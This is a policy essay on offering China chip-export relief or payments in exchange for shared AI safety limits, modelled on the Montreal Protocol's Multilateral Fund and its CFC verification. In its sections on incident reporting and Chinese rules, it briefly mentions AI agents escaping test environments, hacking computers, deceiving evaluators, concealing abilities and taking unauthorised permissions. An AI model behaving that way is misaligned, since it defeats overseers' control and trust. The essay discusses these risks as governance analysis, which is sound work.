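# Could Side-Payments or Access to Chips Bring Chinese AI Labs Under Common Limits?

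## Chinese AI labs, chip controls and the meaning of common limits

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models, and several allies have restricted sales of the machines that make such chips. Some writers on AI policy propose a trade in which Washington would relax those restrictions, or offer computing power, money or some other benefit, and China would hold its AI developers to the same safety limits as American ones. They usually cite as a precedent the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The fund paid developing countries, including China, to give up ozone-destroying chemicals. Other writers would put more pressure on China before offering any relief, and some think chips and safety should never be negotiated together.

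Any such bargain would be struck with the government in Beijing, which would then have to bind the companies.

### The labs and what they train on

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* cites a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), MiniMax and StepFun. The first four are large internet companies with several other businesses. The other five are younger and depend mainly on their models. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed their shares, and Moonshot is reportedly preparing to do so in Hong Kong, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. He adds that a company whose funding depends on showing growth has reason to release products faster. A delay could therefore hurt such a company more.

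Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces) and anyone can download, run and alter them.

Chinese labs have trained mostly on chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. A single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, but Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many together, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. But compute (the processing power used to train and run models) remains scarce. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe an industry that is designing its hardware and open models around that constraint.

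Training an AI model means adjusting billions of weights until its outputs improve, and nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip suits this work because it performs many thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few at a time, in any order a program needs. The AI chip can keep up this rate only if data arrive fast enough, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. With slower memory, the processor sits idle much of the time. A large training run also spreads over thousands of chips, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

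Very few firms can make advanced AI chips, their memory or the machines that print them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the leading chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them, according to Stanford's AI Index as summarised in Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Micron in the United States makes some. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. A buyer that loses access to any of these firms has almost no other supplier. That gives the controls their force and explains why people who draft AI treaties like to regulate compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such drafts, repeats the argument that compute is a physical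 resource that outsiders can detect, withhold and count.

### What the export controls cover

The US Commerce Department issued the first of the current chip controls on 7 October 2022 and has revised them several times. They apply to three kinds of goods.

The 2022 US rule required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded a set computing speed and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so fell outside the rule. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed, which brought both chips under the rule. The rules also cover chips that foreign companies such as TSMC make with American tools or software. The US government has since let Nvidia sell some chips to China, including the H20 and H200.

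In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory. Huawei can have Ascend processors made in China, but each processor needs this memory beside it, and Chinese memory manufacturers were well behind the Korean ones.

Export controls have covered chipmaking equipment since the first rule, which barred unlicensed sales of American machines to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, and ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

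These goods would be very different concessions in a deal to relax the controls. A shipment of finished chips gives a lab a fixed amount of compute, which loses value as better chips appear. Memory lets Huawei finish more of its own chips. A lithography machine prints circuits for years, and with enough of them China would not need to import chips.

### Three forms of side-payment

A side-payment is a benefit that one party gives another so that it joins an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Here it could take any of these forms:

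- Giving something new. This could be money, time on American cloud computers, or help with safety research. The grants of the Multilateral Fund belong here.
- Lifting an existing restriction. Washington could license chips that it now bars, or free the sale of memory. Whether Beijing would regard this as a payment is doubtful. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which a Chinese standards committee wrote under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, lists export controls among the risks to AI safety, on the ground that "individual countries" use them to cut off supplies of chips and software. Officials who see the controls as a wrong will probably see their removal as overdue.
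- Promising not to add a restriction. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. What China would get from such a deal is that the throttling never comes.

The forms of inducement also differ in what the side offering them gives up. It cannot take back money or chips once it has handed them over, but a cloud provider can close an account. The United States gives up nothing by promising not to add a new restriction, unless it wanted that restriction for its own sake.

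### Three levels of common limits

Common limits are restrictions on developing or releasing advanced AI that bind both Chinese and American labs. Proposed limits range from light to very heavy.

The lightest common limit would be a duty to report incidents. If a lab discovered that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) had escaped a test environment or broken into someone else's computers, it would tell its government, and the two governments would tell each other. Reporting would cause the lab some embarrassment and might reveal a weakness in its security. The two governments already have the beginnings of such an arrangement. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their summit in September 2026, though neither agreed to slow anything down. The channel does not by itself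 oblige any company to report.

A heavier limit is a required test before release. In many of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the results would determine whether a lab may deploy a model or develop it further. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, help with acquiring weapons, or spread copies of itself. Testing delays a release, and failing may prevent it. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, since the developer has little control over copies once people have downloaded them.

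Testing methods are also immature. Small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Two rival governments would have to agree on a pass mark for tests whose makers do not claim that passing proves a system is safe.

The most restrictive limit is a cap or slowdown on training. Most drafts define it by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but their thresholds vary widely. The lowest in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is 10²¹ operations, while other drafts use 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, as the level above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

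DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024, would already exceed every threshold on that list except the highest. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Drafts also differ in what they impose above the compute threshold. Some require audits, others reserve the largest models for a joint international laboratory, and one bans training beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could order a pause. Any fixed compute threshold becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. One proposal in their review would revise the number every couple of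 months.

A slowdown can also be tied to what models can do. Dario Amodei, the head of the American lab Anthropic, proposes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, with an independent evaluator working inside the lab.

A cap would stop a lab from building its next model, which is a bigger sacrifice than a test that delays it by months or a report that causes it some embarrassment. The lab's government would also lose out, since it may be counting on that model for its economy or army. The payment for accepting a cap would therefore have to be larger, and no payment may be enough if the cap locks in the current ranking of the United States and China. Salib assumes that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

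### What Chinese labs already owe

A payment achieves something only if it secures limits beyond the rules Chinese labs must already follow. Those rules are stricter than many outsiders assume in some respects and very lax in others.

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, and Zhao points out in The Indian Express that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as doing so. Certain services must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, the provider must police content, protect users and label AI output. Regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms, so the duties partly cover development. No current rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing presence inside a lab while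 it trains a model.

Narrower texts supplement the Interim Measures. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard in effect since November 2025, sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI services. A binding regulation on human-like AI services, in effect since July 2026, bans virtual partners and family members for minors, as explained in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore that follows Chinese AI safety policy. These rules mostly protect users of AI services and do little to address models that are dangerous before anybody uses them.

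A deal would add least to China's domestic rules in the area of incident reporting. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. That duty would presumably apply if an AI agent broke into an outside system. An agreement could add a requirement that Beijing pass the report on.

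China is also tightening its rules on agents without any payment. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If an American negotiator paid for such a standard today, the payment might be for something China was about to do anyway.

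TC260's Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, is non-binding guidance and carries no penalty. It describes models that deceive their evaluators, conceal their abilities, refuse instructions and take permissions nobody gave them. Its preface warns that AI which improves itself may develop beyond human control. Worried American researchers describe similar risks. However, the framework also calls promoting innovation the "first priority". It may still affect companies. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company.

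In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments that included testing their models for risks and being more open about safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, is central to such commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It also runs safety assessments for which companies can register their models, issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

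Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside at least one release over the past year, a figure cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. This count is generous, since a developer qualifies with one report on one model. SemiAnalysis counted individual models instead. Of the 857 that nine developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, it could match a published safety result to 31, or 3.6%, and only nine had one by launch day. It found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together. Both counts include only published results, and labs may do much more testing than they publish.

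SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. Several of them publish long safety reports for major models, but no comprehensive federal law guarantees that they disclose incidents, and Amodei's embedded evaluator is still a proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American xAI and the French Mistral. American labs therefore face few binding limits so far that Chinese labs could be asked to match. Washington would have to impose a required test for dangerous capabilities, or a cap on training, at home before it could pay China to accept the same measure.

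## How the Multilateral Fund paid countries to give up CFCs

Industrialised countries had already committed to cutting their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when they began paying poorer countries to do the same. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals to cool refrigerators, make insulating foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes skin cancer. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialised members to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Developing countries that used little could start ten years later.

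### Why China and India stayed out

Neither China nor India joined the Protocol in 1987. Both expected to put refrigerators in many homes, and CFCs were the cheapest way to do it. The Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts for ten years only while it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Americans then used about four times that much, so even after a 50% cut they could have used twice as much per person as Indians were allowed. Under the 1987 text, richer members were to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, but it named no sum and created no fund.

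The two governments wanted money to cover the extra cost of doing without CFCs. They also wanted the technology for making substitutes, and a few Western chemical companies owned most of that technology.

China and India had a lot of leverage, although they used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs at the time. China had about 1.1 billion people and India about 850 million. If their consumption had risen to the 0.3 kilograms per person that the Protocol allowed, they would have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production at the time. Outside the Protocol they had no ceiling, and their consumption could have offset most of the cuts other countries were making.

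Members met in London in June 1990 to tighten the treaty, and China and India attended as non-members. Mostafa Tolba, director of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), reminded delegates that two of the countries still outside the treaty held over a third of mankind, according to the official record, UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). He said there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on incentives for such countries.

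The members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and set up an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. They could add up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". Negotiators had China and India in mind, at $40 million each, though the text named no countries. Margaret Thatcher likewise offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the larger total, $240 million, and put the American share at a quarter.

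At the close of the meeting, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and China's delegate both promised to recommend it at home. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. According to a minister's account in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the members' meeting in June 1991 welcomed China's decision and raised the interim fund to $200 million. By then 17 countries had joined in a year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The Fund can't be credited with all 17, since the Protocol was also closing its members' markets to non-members.

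The countries that paid did not want to do the same elsewhere. A delegate from "a major potential contributor" told the London meeting that nobody should view the programme as a precedent for other negotiations. UNEP's record does not name his country, but the description fits the United States, which had resisted a new fund until that month. The members also wrote into the treaty that the arrangement would not prejudge what they might do about other environmental problems.

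### Who pays, who qualifies and who decides

Industrialised members pay into the fund in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations budget, and the first scale capped any country's share at 25%. In 1991 the shares of the $53.3 million total were $13.3 million for the United States, $7.1 million for Japan, $6.3 million for the Soviet Union and $5.1 million for West Germany. The treaty requires this money to come on top of other aid. A government may deliver up to a fifth of its contribution through its own projects.

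A country qualifies for money if it is a developing country and stays below the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. Article 5 of the treaty sets these conditions, so the Fund calls recipients "Article 5 countries". Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates counted as developing countries but used too much, so they appear on the first list of payers. A delegate from one non-member complained in London that his country's consumption left it stranded between the rules for rich countries and those for poor ones.

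An Executive Committee of fourteen countries decides what to fund. Seven seats go to countries that pay into the fund and seven to countries that qualify for money from it. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. If all fourteen members vote, for example, the seven payers and three recipients would have the ten votes needed for two-thirds, but the decision would still fail because three is not a majority of the seven recipients. Several developing countries had asked in London for a committee directly under the members' authority. They got more say than they have at the World Bank, where votes depend largely on shareholding.

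The committee leaves most of the work within countries to other agencies. UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, joined later by the UN's industrial development agency, help governments draw up national programmes and prepare projects. Under the 1990 rules, any project with agreed costs above $500,000 needed the committee's approval.

In its early years the committee mostly approved single projects, such as the conversion of one refrigerator factory, so the Fund could pay one factory to give up CFCs while another in the same country used more of them. From the late 1990s the committee moved to agreements that covered a whole industry or country and set a limit for each year. It released the next instalment once an outside check had confirmed that the country had kept to the limit. Instalments could also have other conditions. A later agreement published by UNEP covered HCFCs,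 weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many uses. It required the government to confirm, before receiving the money, that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas.

Article 5 also protects recipients by making their capacity to comply depend on the promised money and technology. If these fall short, a developing country can notify the other members that it cannot meet its obligations. Nobody may then start the non-compliance procedure against it until the members have met and decided what to do. Payers who fall short therefore lose some of their right to complain, just as a country that misses its limit can lose an instalment.

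The promise on technology was weaker. Members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and most favourable terms, but private companies owned the patents. A delegate from a developing country pointed out in London that rich countries could pass laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology.

### How the Fund calculates incremental cost

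The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs a country bears because it complies. The 1990 rules require the applicant to choose the most cost-effective option, count nothing twice and subtract any savings from the change. They allow payment for higher running costs only for a transition period.

Suppose a factory that blows refrigerator insulation with CFCs applies for a grant (the numbers are invented):

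- New machines and retraining cost $900,000, but $200,000 of that buys extra capacity that the owner wanted anyway. That leaves $700,000.
- The substitute costs $100,000 more a year, and the new machines save $40,000 a year in energy. If the Fund covers two years of the difference, it adds $120,000.
- The agreed cost is now $820,000. A foreign company owns a quarter of the factory, and the Fund does not subsidise foreign owners from rich countries, so the grant falls to $615,000.

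The comparison is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened if the country had not complied. A factory's owner knows it better than the Fund does and has an incentive to say that the old machines would have lasted another fifteen years. Payment can also tempt people to build something in order to be compensated for closing it, so the committee refused to pay for converting CFC-using capacity installed after July 1995. It negotiated the rest, which is why the word "agreed" is in the treaty.

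The sums involved are modest for a programme of this reach. From 1991 to 2025 the committee approved about $4.49 billion and the Fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 the committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The Fund credits itself with ending the production and use of 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the harm each does. The approved funding comes to less than $9 a kilogram, even counting administration and the Fund's newer work on greenhouse gases.

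The political scientists Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman assessed the Fund in 1996 and called it a "partial success story" in their title. They credited it with helping to bring the large developing countries into the Protocol, but found that it had been slow to turn money into reductions. That criticism was fair at the time, because China's CFC output was still growing, as its grace period allowed, and the biggest closure was three years away.

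### Closing China's CFC plants

According to Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the United Nations, China became the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals after industrialised countries shut their own plants in 1996. Converting the factories that used CFCs would achieve little if Chinese plants kept making the chemicals cheaply. In March 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay $150 million to close all the Chinese plants over ten years. The British environmental news service edie reported this alongside $30 million for projects in other developing countries, so the China agreement was much larger than the committee's ordinary business.

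A subgroup of the committee negotiated the terms. Its members were Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States, according to the committee's 1999 report, published by UNEP. So China helped draft the agreement under which it would be paid. India, which concluded a similar agreement later that year, also helped draft China's.

The incremental cost of closing a plant, unlike that of converting a factory, doesn't include a new machine. The 1990 list of eligible costs includes "premature retirement or enforced idleness", which in practice means the profit that the plant would still have earned. There are also the costs of severance pay and dismantling the equipment. Auditors could estimate each of these, but China and the payers negotiated the total. China was making roughly 50,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, so the price was about $3 for each kilogram of annual output it permanently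 gave up.

The agreement set a national production limit for every year, falling to zero by 2010 apart from exempted uses. To meet these limits, Beijing gave each producer a quota and reduced it year by year. Plants that closed had to destroy their equipment so that they could not reopen. Teams working for the World Bank visited the plants to verify output. They could check the production ledgers against purchases of raw materials, since making a tonne of CFC consumes a fairly fixed amount of carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. A plant that under-reported its output would have had to falsify its purchases as well. Once the teams had confirmed a year's figures, the Fund could pay the next instalment.

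China closed all but one of its remaining CFC plants in July 2007, about two and a half years ahead of schedule. It kept a small amount of production for asthma inhalers.

Many factories had switched from CFCs to HCFCs, which also damage ozone and later had to be phased out. In 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production by 2030, according to ACHR News' *April 25, 2013* (2013). Donor countries could fairly ask why they were paying to remove a substitute that the treaty had allowed and the Fund had often paid for.

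### The ban on trade with non-members

Besides funding the switch away from CFCs, the Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from those countries from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Members were to consider extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. They later decided that this was impractical because customs officers cannot tell whether a manufacturer used CFCs to clean a circuit board.

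The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the ban was partly meant to stop companies from moving their CFC plants to countries that had not signed. The ban also made staying out expensive, because a non-member would lose foreign supplies of CFCs and foreign customers for its refrigerators. These losses grew as more countries joined.

The trade restrictions are central to the economist Scott Barrett's explanation of the Protocol's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Ozone protection is a public good, so a country that stays out still benefits from what others pay for. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions removed the advantage of staying out. Once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too, and members rarely had to impose the restrictions.

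A threat to ban trade works only if outsiders believe it, and they may doubt it because a ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Here the members had a reason to follow through, because if they had kept trading with non-members, CFC production could have moved to those countries, wasting the members' own cuts.

### When a country joins

The combined effect of payment and penalty fits in one line. A country joins when

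own benefit + payment + avoided trade loss ≥ cost of complying.

"Own benefit" here means the extra protection that the country gets from its own cuts. It does not include the benefit of other countries' cuts, because the country would get that anyway.

Suppose that complying costs a country 10, that its own cuts are worth 3 to it, and that it would lose 4 in trade by staying out. Joining is then worth 3 + 4 = 7 to the country, which is 3 less than the cost. The trade ban alone is therefore not enough, but adding a payment of 3 is. Without the ban, the payment would have to be 7.

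For ten such countries, the payers need 30 with the ban and 70 without it. The saving also depends on how many countries have already joined. If members account for only half of the country's trade, its loss from staying out might be 2 instead of 4, and the payment rises to 5. Each new member therefore slightly lowers the payment needed to bring in the next, which is the tipping effect Barrett describes.

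The recipient's cuts must also be worth at least as much to the payers as the payment. CFC cuts easily met this condition. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Protocol's benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, exceeded the American cost by more than a hundred to one. That estimate depends heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but even if it was ten times too high, a contribution of $13 million a year would still have been well worth making.

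The payment and the trade loss had different political effects, though they look interchangeable in the arithmetic. China and India had caused very little of the damage to the ozone layer, so a trade ban alone would have made them pay for a problem that richer countries had created. They might have refused on principle, even where joining was in their interest. Payment alone would have cost more and rewarded countries for holding out for a better offer. With the trade ban in force, countries that held out lost trade in the meantime.

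### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

All members had promised to stop making CFCs by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses, and they reported production close to zero. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, a CFC used mainly to make foam, had been falling much more slowly since about 2012. CFC-11 has no natural source and breaks down at a known rate, so scientists can work out emissions from its concentration. Montzka's team found that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so the most likely explanation was new production.

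The global data suggested that the source was in eastern Asia but were not enough to locate it precisely. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and others did so with records from two stations downwind of China, Gosan (on the South Korean island of Jeju) and Hateruma (a small Japanese island near Taiwan). Instruments there measure the air many times a day, and the reading jumps above the background level when the wind has passed over a source. Rigby's team used weather models to reconstruct where the air behind each jump had come from, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground would best reproduce the whole record.

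They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They saw no significant increase in the other regions they could measure, but large parts of the world have no suitable station, so the rest of the rise remained unexplained.

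The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that Chinese foam manufacturers had told it they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Chinese authorities inspected factories and destroyed some illegal production sites.

Emissions then fell quickly. Using the same two stations, Sunyoung Park and others reported in 2021 that eastern China's emissions were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, and below their level before the rise. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had begun to fall a year or two earlier, which suggests that production had stopped and that factories had not just used up their stocks. But Park's team estimated that foam and other products in the region held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, which will leak out over decades.

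Auditors had verified that the plants on their list had closed, and no one has shown that any of them reopened. The new CFC-11 seems to have come from small, unlisted illegal producers. Paying the known producers to stop had not removed the demand, so anyone willing to break the law could still find buyers. Emissions had also been rising for about five years before the first public report.

The scientists who found the problem needed no permission from Beijing and did not depend on Chinese reports. Rules on paper could not have revealed it, and neither could more audits of the same plants. A similar problem now exists with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making one of the HCFCs. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between the emissions that countries report and what atmospheric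 monitoring implies. More monitoring stations would help locate the sources, but possible host countries worry about legal liability and control over their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), a report on the members' meeting in Kigali this November.

### Four conditions behind the success

Some proposals for AI would copy the Fund or its trade ban. The original arrangement seems to have relied most on four conditions.

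1. The recipient wanted the substitute. China wanted refrigerators, and it had no particular attachment to the chemical inside them. A converted factory went on making much the same product and could sell it to countries that had banned the old one. Indian companies did complain about the prices that foreign patent holders asked for substitutes, so what they objected to was the bill.

2. The payment did not arm a rival. Foam machines and severance pay added nothing that mattered to China's military power. The London meeting took place barely a year after the killings around Tiananmen Square, while Western governments still had sanctions on China, including a ban on arms sales. They were nevertheless willing to fund its chemical industry. American companies such as DuPont also stood to sell the substitutes, so a country that gave up CFCs was a potential customer.

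3. Compliance could be checked. CFCs came from a limited number of known plants with traceable raw materials, and whatever escaped ended up in air that anyone could sample from outside the country. Cheating on the scale of a few thousand tonnes a year was possible for some time. Cheating on the scale of China's old industry would have shown up much sooner.

4. Payment was dependable. China accepted a ten-year schedule from governments that vote money for only three years at a time, and it could do so because they had a record of renewing the Fund. The budgets published by the Multilateral Fund stayed between $450 million and $573 million in every three-year period from 1994 to 2023, then jumped to $965 million for 2024–2026. Some contributors paid late, above all former Soviet states in the 1990s, but the money never stopped.

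The Fund may now be less dependable. At Kigali the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier periods. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the Protocol's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the budget covers roughly 40 to 57% of it. Many delegates said the budget was too small. If the shortfall keeps developing countries from meeting their limits, they may invoke Article 5 and tell the contributing countries so.

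## The case for offering chips or other benefits

People who favor offering China chips or other benefits in exchange for limits on AI start from the fact that Chinese labs are behind. If both countries stopped building larger models tomorrow, American companies would keep their better models and larger stocks of chips, while Chinese companies would lose their chance to catch up. Because the same rule would hurt China more, Beijing could refuse it for much the same reason that India refused the original Montreal Protocol, which would have kept India's use of ozone-depleting chemicals per person far below America's.

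Someone then has to make up the difference, and the United States could do so by licensing chip sales to China. When Nvidia sells a chip to Alibaba, Nvidia makes a profit and the American taxpayer pays nothing. Alibaba may value the chip at well above its price, because Chinese suppliers can't make enough good ones. A licence therefore looks like a good concession to offer, since it costs the United States little and is valuable to China.

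Access to foreign chips may not stay valuable to China, which is trying to build its own chip industry. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warned that if China succeeded, an agreement based on withholding chips would be seriously weakened unless China had already joined it. If that is right, there is reason to make the offer early, while China still needs the chips.

However, being behind doesn't make every limit harder for Chinese labs to accept. A freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead, but a fixed ceiling on training compute could shrink it, because labs at the ceiling would have to stop adding compute while labs below it kept growing. The size of the payment therefore depends a lot on which limit Washington asks for.

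### Four proposals, mostly written for other countries

O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, took his title from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members of O'Keefe's scheme would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

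Developers would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. National law would still govern models without such capabilities, and common rules would decide whether and how developers could release the others. Experts from an international body would inspect each country's enforcement, and member countries would also assess one another. Members could expel a country that broke the rules, which would cut it off from advanced hardware and software. In return for accepting these terms, a country could choose from subsidised access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training for its own specialists, and cash.

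O'Keefe's scheme is mainly for the United States and its democratic allies, which would form its core, and for poorer countries, which would receive most of the benefits. He left open whether non-democracies could join. The benefits would need some changes to suit China, because subsidised access to an American model is worth much less to a government that wants its own developers to succeed than to a country with no AI industry. O'Keefe treats China as a competing donor, which may attract poorer countries by offering technology with fewer conditions.

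He also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had received. That is a bigger problem with China than with a small country, because China has labs that could immediately use them to build something more advanced.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closer to proposing a trade of chips for safety. Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states that don't meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agency for AI would set safety rules and check that each government enforced them on its own labs. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced AI chips in large numbers.

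Members would also have to track their chips. Belfield would begin with a registry, which he thinks could at first rely on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would then add random audits and, later, monitoring devices on the chips. He argues that the restriction would be narrow, since it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, citing hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American fears of espionage. But he says his agreement would give China a "path for loosening" the controls if others could verify its assurances. He was comparing this with controls that he described as cutting off all access to advanced chips. Washington has since let Nvidia sell the H20 and H200 without getting any limits on Chinese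 labs in return, so it has already given away part of what Belfield's agreement would have offered.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, summarise a plan that they and others published in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether each government applied agreed standards to the AI developers on its territory. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

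Any country that met the standards would qualify, so the plan could cover China with little change. But China would mainly be avoiding a penalty, as with the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. Scholefield and colleagues point out that if leading AI countries such as the United States and China adopted such an arrangement, others would have a strong incentive to sign. China would then be a founding member, with no obvious claim to a payment for joining.

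If China stayed out, the import ban would be very hard to apply. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs because customs officers could not recognise them. Officers inspecting a Chinese pump similarly could not tell whether an AI model had helped to design it. Members of an AI agreement could ban every product that AI might have helped to design, but that would stop a large part of China's exports and badly hurt the importing countries, so Beijing might well doubt that they would do it.

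*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) covers the widest range of payments. Countries that lead in AI could share resources for building it (such as compute and data), access to finished systems, or money, for example a portion of company profits or tax revenue. One motive listed in the paper is to draw countries into common safety rules by making the benefits depend on compliance. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities, and that a powerful country could use it to coerce a weaker one.

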